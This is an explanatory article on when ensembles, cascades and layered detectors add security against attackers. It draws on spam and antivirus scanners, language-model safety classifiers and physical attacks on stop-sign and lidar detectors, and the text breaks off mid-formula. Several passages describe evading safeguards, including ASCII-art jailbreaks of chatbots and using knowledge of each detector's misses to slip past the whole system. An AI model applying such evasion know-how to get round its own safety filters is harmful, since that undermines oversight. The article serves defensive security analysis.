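# Ensembles and layers of detectors under attack: what a blocked attack shows about the parts, and when combining detectors adds security

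## Detectors, attackers and the rules for combining detectors

A detector is a program that examines an email, a file, an image or a message and decides whether to raise an alarm. Spam filters and antivirus scanners are detectors. Companies now also use detectors with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking. A car's perception software has a similar task when it looks for a stop sign in a camera image. Every detector gets some inputs wrong, so operators often run several together, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

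It is hard to check whether combining detectors adds security when an attacker is trying to evade them. Suppose an attacker builds a file that fools one scanner every time, and the combined system blocks it. The combination may be strong, or the attacker may have tried to fool only that scanner. To tell which, we need to know which detectors the attacker was trying to fool and how the system combines their verdicts.

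### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

Most detectors work in two steps. They compute a score, a number that rises the more suspicious an input looks, and then compare it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe detectors that look for cyberattack requests among the prompts people send to Gemini, Google's language model. Stripped of detail, their decision rule is

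f(x, τ) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the input, s(x) its score, τ the threshold, and 1 means "flag". The score in their case comes from a probe, a small model that reads the internal numbers the language model computes anyway while processing the prompt. That makes it very cheap to run.

A detector's miss, or false negative, is a harmful input that it lets through, and its false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless input that it flags. The miss rate is a share of the harmful inputs and the false-alarm rate is a share of the harmless ones, so they need separate tests. Antivirus testers run both, because a scanner that flagged every file would miss no malware but would be unusable. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) covers 10,000 test cases of malware on Windows machines. Its companion test on clean files, AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026),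 explains that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor who accepts false positives.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters Anthropic builds around its Claude models. In several experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would mean ten thousand refusals a day, most of them presumably to people who wanted nothing harmful. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Without false-alarm rates, miss rates are therefore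 close to meaningless, and so are comparisons between one detector and several.

### Inputs built to fool a detector

Some misses are bad luck. An adversarial input is one that somebody has constructed so that the detector gets it wrong. Spammers were early practitioners: they added characters to their emails to get past filters, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, recall in their survey of the field. For image classifiers the survey states the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier f and an image x that it labels l, find the image x′ that solves

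minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = l′, with l′ ≠ l,

while keeping every pixel within its legal range. In words: make the smallest change that flips the label.

Identifying the smallest change to an image requires a measure of size. A common one is the L2 (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of about 0.55. Changing a single value by 0.55 gives the same distance. A limit on L2 distance therefore caps the overall change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image.

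An attacker who can see inside the model can use the gradient to find how to change all the pixels at once so that the detector's score falls fastest. The attacker makes a small change in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the score falls below the threshold or the changes to the image reach the permitted limit.

Distance is a poor measure of attacks on text, which has no pixels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that censors the word when it is written in plain English then supplies the harmful information. The two prompts look nothing alike but mean the same thing. For attacks on language models, which practitioners call jailbreaks, a more useful measure is the attack success rate,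 the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the system as deployed.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker aims at

An attacker with full ("white-box") access to a model knows its architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with query ("black-box") access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If the output is a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many small trials. If it is only a verdict, the attacker has to find the boundary between "flagged" and "not flagged" by trial and error. This is slower but quite feasible; according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

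An attacker without full access to the target can train a substitute model, use full access to that model to compute an attack, and try the result on the target. An attack transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that attribute this to models learning intersecting decision boundaries for the same task. Transfer matters for combined systems because an attack on one component may also fool other components that the attacker never considered.

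A static attacker does not adjust the attack to the defence in place, and may just replay jailbreaks collected from the internet. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack for it. This distinction is separate from how much access the attacker has, though people tend to confuse the two. An attacker with full access to an image classifier can compute gradients on it and still be static with respect to the filter in front of it. An adaptive attacker may only be able to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues describe a field that kept publishing defences after testing them against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them.

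Attacks on combined systems differ in what the attacker optimised against. A component-tuned attack is an input made to fool one detector without regard to the others, while a joint attack is made to fool the whole combination.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector built from several models. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

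### Four ways to merge verdicts

An ensemble combines the outputs of several components into one decision using a fixed rule. Under the any-alarm rule, the system flags an input if at least one component flags it. Under the all-alarm rule, every component must flag it, and under a majority vote, more than half must. Under averaging, the system takes the mean of the components' scores, rather than counting their verdicts, and applies a single threshold to it.

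These rules can give different results for the same input. In an invented example, three detectors, each with a threshold of 0.5, give input A scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30, and input B scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10.

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | flagged | flagged |
| All-alarm | passed | passed |
| Majority vote | passed | flagged |
| Averaged scores, threshold 0.5 | flagged (mean 0.55) | passed (mean 0.42) |

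Averaging detectors' scores can give a different result from a majority vote, because the average takes into account how confident each detector is. If two of three detectors weakly favor flagging an input and the third is very confident that it is harmless, the vote flags the input but the average can still clear it.

Researchers have for years applied such rules to the results of VirusTotal, a service that passes each submitted file to dozens of antivirus engines and reports all their verdicts. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports that in most papers that use its 71 verdicts, researchers choose a number t and call a file malicious if at least t engines flag it. Setting t = 1 gives the any-alarm rule, t = 71 the all-alarm rule, and t = 36 a majority vote.

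The any-alarm rule catches much of the malware but also flags some harmless programs. In *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015), two engines combined by this rule detected 96% of the malware, and adding a third raised that to 98%. The paper says these figures may be optimistic, partly because much of the malware was more than two years old. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) used up to 59 engines and found that at least one of them flagged around 10% of the harmless programs, 94 in one test set and 105 in the other. Only 11 harmless programs were flagged by more than five engines. The paper leaves open the possibility that some of the flagged programs were malicious, so 10% is best read as an upper estimate.

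Researchers who label Android apps mostly set t low, but above 1. *MH-1M* (2025), a large dataset of such apps, recommends t = 4 because a flag from only one or two engines may well be a false positive. On one set of recent apps, *Maat* (2020) got more accurate labels by requiring three or four flags than by requiring one flag or flags from half of all engines. But the accuracy of these rules shifted within four months as the engines' verdicts changed, and *Maat* concludes that no fixed number of flags stays right for long. These figures come from collections of existing files, so they do not measure how well a rule works against an attacker who knows t and builds a file to get fewer than t flags.

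### Two designs that share the name "cascade"

In a cascade, the components run in sequence, and an earlier component's output determines whether or how the system uses a later component. The term covers two designs with nearly opposite logic, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

A chain of vetoes applies the any-alarm rule in sequence, so any stage can block. Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's earlier filters as working this way. One classifier examined the user's prompt and a second examined the model's reply, so a harmful exchange had to get past both.

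In an escalation chain, a first stage that needs little compute selects what goes to a second stage that needs more. The replacement that Cunningham and colleagues built runs a small classifier on every exchange and sends only those it flags, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The rest pass. Because a first-stage flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, the designers can tolerate more false positives at that stage. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one on everything takes 0.33 and running the large one on a tenth of the traffic takes 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for roughly 77% of the total, which matches the paper's figure.

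When a small classifier passes only the exchanges it flags to a large one, the system refuses only if both flag the exchange. This is an all-alarm rule, so an attacker who evades the small classifier doesn't have to evade the large one.

Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. A prompt passes if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and the system flags it if the score reaches the upper one. A costly language model judges only the cases in between. Because the probe alone can pass or flag a prompt, the system follows neither the any-alarm nor the all-alarm rule. On their test data, it consulted the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. The phishing detector in the NIST taxonomy works similarly, but hands its uncertain cases to human analysts.

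### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

"Defence in depth" began as a military term, and the US National Security Agency brought it into information security. There it means placing several different controls between an attacker and the target, so that when one fails another is still in place. Safety engineers reason in much the same way. Fire protection at a nuclear plant has to prevent fires, put out those that start, and ensure that the reactor can shut down safely despite them.

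The best-known image for layered defence comes from the study of accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a psychologist's short article for doctors, compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the layer's weaknesses, and they keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but a hazard gets through when the holes in many slices momentarily line up.

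People read the Swiss cheese model in different ways. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them from health care quality work. When asked how the model suggests making a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice, although the model supports both. Perneger also observes that the image emphasizes randomness over deliberate action. In his account, the holes open and close at random and an accident happens when they line up by chance, whereas an attacker can search for holes that line up.

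Adding a slice helps only if the layers fail on different inputs, whether the hazard is chance or an attacker. Two slices with holes in the same places stop no more than one slice does. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for health care quality, notes that the picture may wrongly suggest that the holes are positioned independently. Its example is surgery on the wrong side of the body. Three checks guard against that mistake, but the hurry of an emergency can defeat them all: the technologist mislabels the X-ray, nobody marks the site because the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room.

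## What a failed attack on the whole shows about the parts

Whether layers fail together depends on which inputs each one misses, which a miss rate doesn't show. Two detectors that each miss 30% of attacks may miss the same 30% or have no misses in common. A detector's miss set is the set of harmful inputs it fails to flag. If a combination decides by counting its components' verdicts, we can work out what it misses from their miss sets with elementary set algebra.

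### Miss sets under three rules

Let detectors A, B and C examine the same input, and write M_A, M_B and M_C for their miss sets. Under the any-alarm rule a single flag stops the input, so the combination misses only what all three miss. Its miss set is the intersection:

M_any = M_A ∩ M_B ∩ M_C.

Under the all-alarm rule a single detector that fails to flag lets the input through, so the miss set is the union:

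M_all = M_A ∪ M_B ∪ M_C.

A majority vote misses whatever at least two of the three miss:

M_maj = (M_A ∩ M_B) ∪ (M_A ∩ M_C) ∪ (M_B ∩ M_C).

Algaith (2019), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth*, writes these rules as 1-out-of-N, N-out-of-N and r-out-of-N, where r is the number of flags the system requires. A system that requires r flags from N detectors misses an input when at least N − r + 1 of them miss it. If a researcher calls a file malicious when at least four of VirusTotal's 71 engines flag it, a malicious file has to get past at least 68 engines to avoid that label.

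Take 20 attack inputs, numbered 1 to 20. Detector A misses 1 to 6, B misses 5 to 10, and C misses 6 and 11 to 14.

| Inputs | Detectors that miss them | Any-alarm | Majority vote | All-alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A | blocks | blocks | misses |
| 5 | A and B | blocks | misses | misses |
| 6 | A, B and C | misses | misses | misses |
| 7–10 | B | blocks | blocks | misses |
| 11–14 | C | blocks | blocks | misses |
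| 15–20 | none | blocks | blocks | blocks |

Alone, A and B each miss 30% of the attacks and C misses 25%. Together they miss 5% under the any-alarm rule (input 6), 10% by majority vote (inputs 5 and 6) and 70% under the all-alarm rule (inputs 1 to 14), which is more than twice the miss rate of any one of them alone.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) calls the share of attacks that at least one tool detects the "collective detection power". This is the complement of the any-alarm miss rate, and here it is 19 out of 20. In the antivirus experiments that the survey cites, several programs together still missed some infections.

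Under the any-alarm rule, an attack must evade every component to succeed, but a harmless input causes a false alarm if even one component flags it. In Algaith's tests of static analysis tools, which search source code for vulnerabilities, the any-alarm rule found more of the vulnerable code, while the all-alarm rule raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities.

Majority voting works poorly when only a few detectors can detect an attack. *TAD* (2022) describes several detectors that look for tampering in the data a network intrusion detection system uses. Some attacks alter only a handful of features, so most of the detectors receive only unaltered data and vote "legitimate". The paper therefore predicts that majority voting will do worst among the rules it considers.

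All of this assumes that the detectors receive the same input, which is not always true of layers that run in sequence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studies a stack of seven safeguards around a language model. One safeguard adds instructions before the conversation, and another submits several copies of the prompt with some characters changed. A later detector may therefore receive different text from what the attacker typed, and its miss set in the stack may differ from the one measured on the original prompts.

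### Averaged scores follow no such rule

Averaging three detectors' scores can miss an attack that two of them flag, if the third scores it low enough. For example, scores of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.42, below a threshold of 0.5. If the lowest score were 0.35, the mean would be 0.52 and the average would flag the attack, though each detector's verdict would be the same. So no rule based on miss sets alone can predict what an average will do, because miss sets record which detectors failed but not by how much.

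If every detector scores an input on the same side of a shared threshold, the mean falls on that side too, because it lies between the lowest and highest scores. In the 20-input example, an averaging system would certainly miss input 6 and catch inputs 15 to 20. Whether it catches the other 13 depends on the scores.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, prove that an averaged pair of image classifiers can go wrong only on images that at least one member gets wrong. When there are more than two labels, the average can be right even if both members are wrong. For example, if one classifier labels a cat "dog" and the other labels it "deer", each with "cat" as a close second, the average may come out as "cat".

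They also counted how often members disagreed on attacked CIFAR-10 images. In a pair built with ADP, an earlier method for making members differ, exactly one member was wrong on 24.8% of the images. The average was right on 17.2% of all images and wrong on 7.6%, so it was wrong in nearly a third of the cases where only one member was. The count assumes that an image that fools both members also fools the average.

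*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) hypothesizes that an ensemble's robustness depends on the size of a shared region, meaning the images within a fixed distance of the original that all its members get wrong. This is exactly right for the any-alarm rule. For an average, the shared region would undercount the images that fool the ensemble, since the 7.6% lie outside it.

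### From the part to the whole and back again

An attacker who tunes inputs on detector A ends up with some or all of inputs 1 to 6. Whether an input that gets past A also gets past the combination depends on how the detectors are combined. Under the all-alarm rule it does, because one miss is enough. The same is true when a component can pass an input on its own, like the small classifier at the front of an escalation chain. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, add a case in which the attacker breaks into one of several redundant servers and uses it to corrupt the rest, so that compromising one brings down the system. Under the any-alarm rule, if the components can't interfere with each other, an input that gets past one may still be blocked by another. Inputs 1 to 5 all get past A, for example, but the combination blocks them all.

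An attack that the combination blocks can still get past some of its parts. The combination blocked inputs 1 to 5, but all five got past A. Input 5 also got past B, and only C stopped it.

These two inferences are logically equivalent, because saying that every attack that beats A also beats the whole is the same as saying that A blocks every attack the whole blocks. People easily reject the first form, since fooling one scanner doesn't mean fooling the system, but they rely on the second when they take a blocked attack as a sign that the scanner works.

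A combination of detectors can block most of the attacks that beat one of its parts. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of manipulated images by taking the highest of their scores, which amounts to the any-alarm rule. Only 18% of the images tuned to fool one detector fooled a particular one of the others, so the combination would catch at least 82% of the images that beat the detector they were tuned on.

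How much an outcome shows about the parts depends on the rule. For three detectors it comes to this:

| Rule | If the system blocks an attack | If the attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | at least one detector flagged it | all three missed it |
| Majority vote | at least two flagged it | at least two missed it |
| All-alarm | all three flagged it | at least one missed it |
| Averaged scores, shared threshold | at least one flagged it | at least one missed it |

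Under the any-alarm rule, a block is therefore weak evidence about any particular detector, because a flag from any one of them is enough to cause it. If an attack succeeds, every detector missed it. To find out how a particular detector did on a blocked input, one has to check its own verdict, which the system may not have computed if it stops at the first flag.

### From some failed attacks to a robust whole

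Suppose the attacker tries inputs 1 to 5, fails each time and gives up. The operator sees a perfect record, but the combination would miss input 6, which the attacker never tried.

Concluding that a system is robust because some attacks failed requires a reason to think other attacks would fail too. The tester may have run every possible input, which is feasible if there are only 20. A mathematical proof may cover every change to an input up to a certain size. A strong search for inputs that get past the whole combination of detectors gives weaker support, but it is often the best available. A search against detector A alone doesn't give that support, because it isn't guided towards inputs that detectors B and C also miss.

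A failed attack on an ensemble doesn't show that its members are robust, as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) illustrates. A randomized ensemble picks one of its members at random to classify each image. The paper shows three photographs that both networks in an ensemble classify correctly. APGD, a standard gradient attack, changed each photograph by up to 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale and fooled neither network. ARC, an attack designed for randomized ensembles, fooled both networks on the same photographs within the same limit. Three examples don't establish a success rate, but even one shows that APGD can fail when changes that fool every member exist.

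If the five inputs were a random sample of the attacks to come, five blocks in a row would rule out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 45%. A hundred blocks in a row would lower that bound to about 3%. But attackers don't sample at random. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the right tool for security, but they make an exception for holes that intruders have already found, which intruders may exploit intensively until someone fixes them. In the example, an attacker who has found input 6 will send it every time, so a 5% miss rate over the 20 inputs becomes 100% in practice.

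### From beatable parts to a beatable whole

An attacker who can beat each detector separately can't necessarily beat the combination, though pessimists about combined defences sometimes reason that way. Under the all-alarm rule, beating one detector is enough. Under the any-alarm rule, the attacker needs a single input that beats all the detectors at once. If C caught input 6 and missed only inputs 11 to 14, each detector would still miss at least four inputs, but the any-alarm combination would miss none on the list.

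According to Littlewood and Strigini, the best result that diversity could produce is for each component to succeed in exactly those circumstances where the other fails. This is better than the independent failure that engineers often hope for from redundant components, because independent failures still coincide now and then. Littlewood and Strigini think two intrusion detectors are unlikely to reach this ideal, though nothing in principle prevents designers from coming close to it.

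Averaging has a similar counterexample, but it needs a stricter assumption. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) considers two classifiers and two images, where each classifier gets a different image wrong. It shows that the pair can label both images correctly, whether it averages the scores or uses the higher one. The proof assumes that the classifiers are at least as confident in their right answers as in their wrong ones. That assumption no longer holds if an attacker can push one classifier into a confident mistake, like the score of 0.05 above.

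With language models, it is easy to confuse two senses of "beatable". An attacker who wants a particular piece of harmful information can word the request in endless ways. One wording may get past a filter for unnatural text, and a quite different one may get past a classifier that judges meaning. The attacker can then get the request past either layer, though there may be no single wording that gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat these as separate quantities and argue that neither bounds the other. They add that neither predicts the attacker's success against the full stack, where layers change the input that later layers receive. They say an earlier version of their paper measured the first quantity but described it as if it were the second.

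### The case for judging only the whole

A blocked attack shows little about the parts, but the individual parts may not matter, because harm occurs only when an input gets through the whole system. If an any-alarm combination blocks inputs 1 to 5, the operator loses nothing when A misses them, and money spent on repairing A might do more good elsewhere. Designers may even want parts that are weak alone. To keep false alarms down, they can give each detector a high threshold and a narrow job, and rely on the others for the rest.

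Replacing a detector with a better one can also make the combination worse. Suppose an operator runs only A and C under the any-alarm rule. They share one miss, input 6. A vendor offers a replacement for A that misses only 11, 12 and 13, half as many inputs as A does. C also misses those three, so the new pair lets three attacks through where the old pair let one through. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two best intrusion detectors don't necessarily make the best pair, so evaluating each separately is not enough.

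BlackBerry, which owned the security vendor Cylance, made a version of this argument in July 2019, after researchers at Skylight Cyber published a way round CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that scores files with machine learning. According to Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass*, the technique got over 83% of 384 malicious files past the engine. BlackBerry (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal, since it defeated one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. A follow-up post from BlackBerry (2019) pointed to the company's other products for detection and response. The logic is sound, but a figure for the engine alone shows neither how many of the 384 files would have got past everything a customer might have installed nor that the other layers would have stopped them.

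### When a hidden weakness matters

Bui and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that an ensemble cannot be secure against an attacker with full access unless its members are robust against direct attack. This is false in general, because under the any-alarm rule three detectors with no shared misses can be secure together even if each can be beaten alone. But they offer it as a hypothesis drawn from averaged image classifiers, where it is much more plausible because one badly fooled member can determine the ensemble's decision.

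A better reply to the case for judging only the whole is that a test of the whole holds only for the configuration tested, on the day it was tested. For example, A and B both miss input 5, and only C stops it. If C crashes, or if someone raises its threshold after complaints about false alarms and it begins to miss input 5, the any-alarm miss rate rises from 5% to 10% even though A and B have not changed. A test of the whole shows only that inputs 5 and 15 were both blocked. A record of each detector's verdicts would also show that all three detectors flag input 15, while only C flags input 5.

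Layers can also weaken while still running. Littlewood and Strigini note that heavy network traffic may change how often an intrusion detector misses attacks, and they recommend measuring this separately under heavy and light load. A system can also depend very heavily on one layer. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a single classifier cut the attack success rate from 0.74 to 0.03, while none of the other six safeguards brought it below 0.65 on its own.

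Someone may also reuse detector A in a product with no other detector, where it misses six attacks in 20. The new owner could not learn this from test results for the original combination. One also cannot assume that the component is the same in both places. Algaith compared nine vendors' antivirus engines as they run on VirusTotal with the same vendors' full products, using 3,605 malware samples collected over 31 days. In most cases the VirusTotal version did better, which surprised her. A full product that contained the identical engine, with identical settings and an any-alarm rule, could not have detected less than the engine alone. Something must have differed, so neither result could substitute for the other.

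Products from different vendors can also share weaknesses. In the Cylance case, CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, reported that the researchers' method would probably expose similar weaknesses in other security products that use machine learning. BlackBerry insisted that the bypass was not universal, but it still repaired the component. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

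Knowing what one part misses also helps an attacker find an input that beats the whole. Under the any-alarm rule, an input beats the whole only if every part misses it. An attacker who picks blindly from the 20 inputs has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing input 6. An attacker who knows which six inputs A misses has a 1 in 6 chance, and one who also knows B's misses has only inputs 5 and 6 to choose from, a 1 in 2 chance. The five inputs from the attack on A therefore helped the attacker, even though the combination blocked them all.

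Defenders can also use the fact that the whole misses no more than its best part does. It means that measurements on the parts put a ceiling on what the whole misses, and Littlewood and Strigini show that the ceiling drops when the measurements are broken down by type of attack. Suppose inputs 1 to 10 are one type and 11 to 20 another. On the first type, A and B each miss 60% and C misses 10%, so the combination misses at most 10%. On the second type, A and B miss nothing, so the combination misses nothing. If half of all attacks are of each type, the ceiling is 5%, which is also the true miss rate in this example. Comparing only overall miss rates would give a ceiling of 25%. But attackers choose the mix, and if they all switch to the first type, the ceiling rises to 10%.

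## When fooling one component does not change what the system does

A driving system has several chances to recover from a mistake by one of its components. The camera records the same stop sign many times as the car approaches. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scans the same road. Tracking and planning software then processes the detections before the car brakes. In 2017, a group at the University of Illinois argued that the camera's movement makes attacks on a car's object detector mostly harmless. The dispute that followed expanded to include the rest of the system.

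### The stop signs that failed on the road

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, noted that a sign grows in the image and changes its angle as a car drives towards it. They believed that an adversarial pattern works only over a narrow range of distances. If so, the car's controller could take a majority vote over recent frames, and the few frames in which the pattern worked would be outvoted.

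To test this, the researchers altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. YOLO, a widely used object detector, found no stop signs in the digital images altered by one of the attacks. On the prints at 0.5 metres, it found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. The researchers also fixed printed signs over a real one and drove towards them. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In the one case they describe, it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

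The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. One pattern, tuned on a traffic-sign classifier, became more effective with distance. YOLO found 47% of the signs with this pattern at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs. A majority vote would also have failed on the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, because YOLO missed most of them. Every attack altered a single image without allowing for the camera's movement, so the experiment did not test attacks designed for a moving camera. The researchers asked whether someone could build a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

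Evtimov, Eykholt and others made physical stop signs that image classifiers misread from many positions. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues explained this by the difference between a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, and a detector, which has to find each object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it. Evtimov's group had cropped each image to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. This makes a distant sign look much like a near one, which removes most of the difficulty that a moving camera creates for the attacker. A detector's boxes are also rarely exact, so the attacker's pattern appears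 in a slightly different place in the box each time, and the detector can use surroundings that the crop removes. Lu and colleagues added that road-sign classifiers are only needed as part of a detector, so an attack on the classifier alone threatens no one. They said there was no evidence yet of a physical attack that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

YOLO and Faster R-CNN did not contain the classifiers that Evtimov's group had fooled, so this result does not show that a system can withstand an attack on one of its parts. The signs may have failed because a detector's boxes shift, or because the pattern did not transfer to a different neural network. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to put the fooled classifier behind a program that finds the boxes and rerun the same videos.

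### Attacks on the detectors themselves

The evidence that Lu and colleagues had found missing appeared within months, some of it from their own work. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by three of the four (Lu, Sibai and Fabry), presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including some on physical objects, though the changes had to be large.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed patterns for stop signs to fool YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, or 1,805 in total. One confident box is enough to detect a sign, as under an any-alarm rule, so the attack lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any box. At each step it also placed and rotated the sign at random, so that the pattern would not depend on one view.

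The researchers covered one stop sign with a full poster and put two rectangular stickers on another, then filmed both signs while approaching from 30 feet (about 9 metres). They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Altered sign | YOLO v2, attacked directly | Faster R-CNN, by transfer |
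|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

A majority vote over all the outdoor frames would miss both signs with YOLO v2 and find both with Faster R-CNN. So the vote that Lu and colleagues proposed could still defeat an attack tuned on a different detector, but not one tuned on the detector in the car. The comparison is limited because the paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign, and because filming began too close to the signs to test Lu and colleagues' suggestion that the vote would already have included many correct frames from further away.

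Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, filled both gaps. They attacked Faster R-CNN, averaging over random changes in the sign's size, position and rotation and over all the regions the detector picks out as possible objects. Then they drove across a car park towards each altered sign from about 200 feet away, with a real stop sign beside it for comparison. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the three altered signs as stop signs in 1 of 405 frames, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367, too few for a vote over frames to recover them.

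Lu and colleagues described the attacks of 2017 fairly accurately. They may have been wrong to expect that the moving camera would also stop an attacker who planned for the movement, but they left that question open.

A second detector might have done better than a vote, but whether it catches what the first one misses depends on both the detector and the sign. Chen and colleagues ran photographs of their signs, taken from 15 positions, through seven other detectors. Six of these found the sign from the 367-frame video in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12. But three of the seven found the sign designed to pass for a person in only 1, 2 and 4 photographs.

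All these detectors are now old, and the percentages are history. They don't show how often a current car would miss an altered sign.

### One object for two sensors

Voting over frames and adding a second detector still rely on the same camera. Developers of driving systems commonly add a lidar and combine its output with the camera's, which is called sensor fusion. Many researchers regarded fusion as a general defence because they assumed an attacker could not fool both sensors at once. The assumption was reasonable given the attacks of the time. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly alters the distances a lidar measures. Lasers could fool lidar-based detectors, but nobody had shown that they could also fool camera-based ones.

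Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption by attacking both sensors with a single object. They altered the object's shape because shape affects both where the laser pulses land and how the object looks in a photograph. They took digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, simulated how each sensor would record them on real roads, and adjusted the surfaces until neither the camera model nor the lidar model detected the object. No point on the surface moved more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

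The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, because no rule for combining the models' outputs could then recover it. They tested four pairings of camera and lidar models from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. Both models missed the cone and the bench in all 100 road scenes, and the toy car in 91 to 97 of them, depending on the pairing. Together, the two models had found every unaltered object.

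Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both models in only 8% of scenes. Using two sensors therefore protected well against accidental damage but not against deliberate shaping. The attack assumed full knowledge of both models, although toy cars shaped to fool one pair of models also fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time.

The physical evidence is more limited. In a real-road test using a car with a lidar, the lidar model detected a 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. The researchers tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, with a cone about a seventh of full size. Both models missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at one.

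Cao and colleagues also tried to defend the system by smoothing the sensor data. This cut the attack's success rate to 66%, but they warn that an attacker could adapt. They suggest adding radar as a third sensor, which might make the attack harder but would not rule it out, because an object's shape affects radar too.

### Why one sensor can be enough

Fusing sensors may not protect a car even when an attack fools only one of them. Some fusion rule could rely on the unaffected sensor and ignore the other, but it would have to identify which sensor that is, and the rule a car actually uses may not do this.

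Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six fusion models by adding a printed pattern to the camera images and leaving the lidar data unchanged. When they put the pattern on an object such as a car, the average detection score for that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while the models detected other objects as well as before. The fusion models lost 79% of their score, compared with 90% for a camera-only model under the same kind of attack, so the lidar helped only a little. Whether a score of 0.156 means a missed object depends on the threshold.

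These models merge the two sensors' data early. A neural network turns each sensor's data into features, which are intermediate numbers that it computes on the way to an answer, and then combines the features before it detects anything. Cheng and colleagues explain the weakness with a simplified model. With one camera feature a and one lidar feature b, it comes down to a merged feature

c = w₁a + w₂b,

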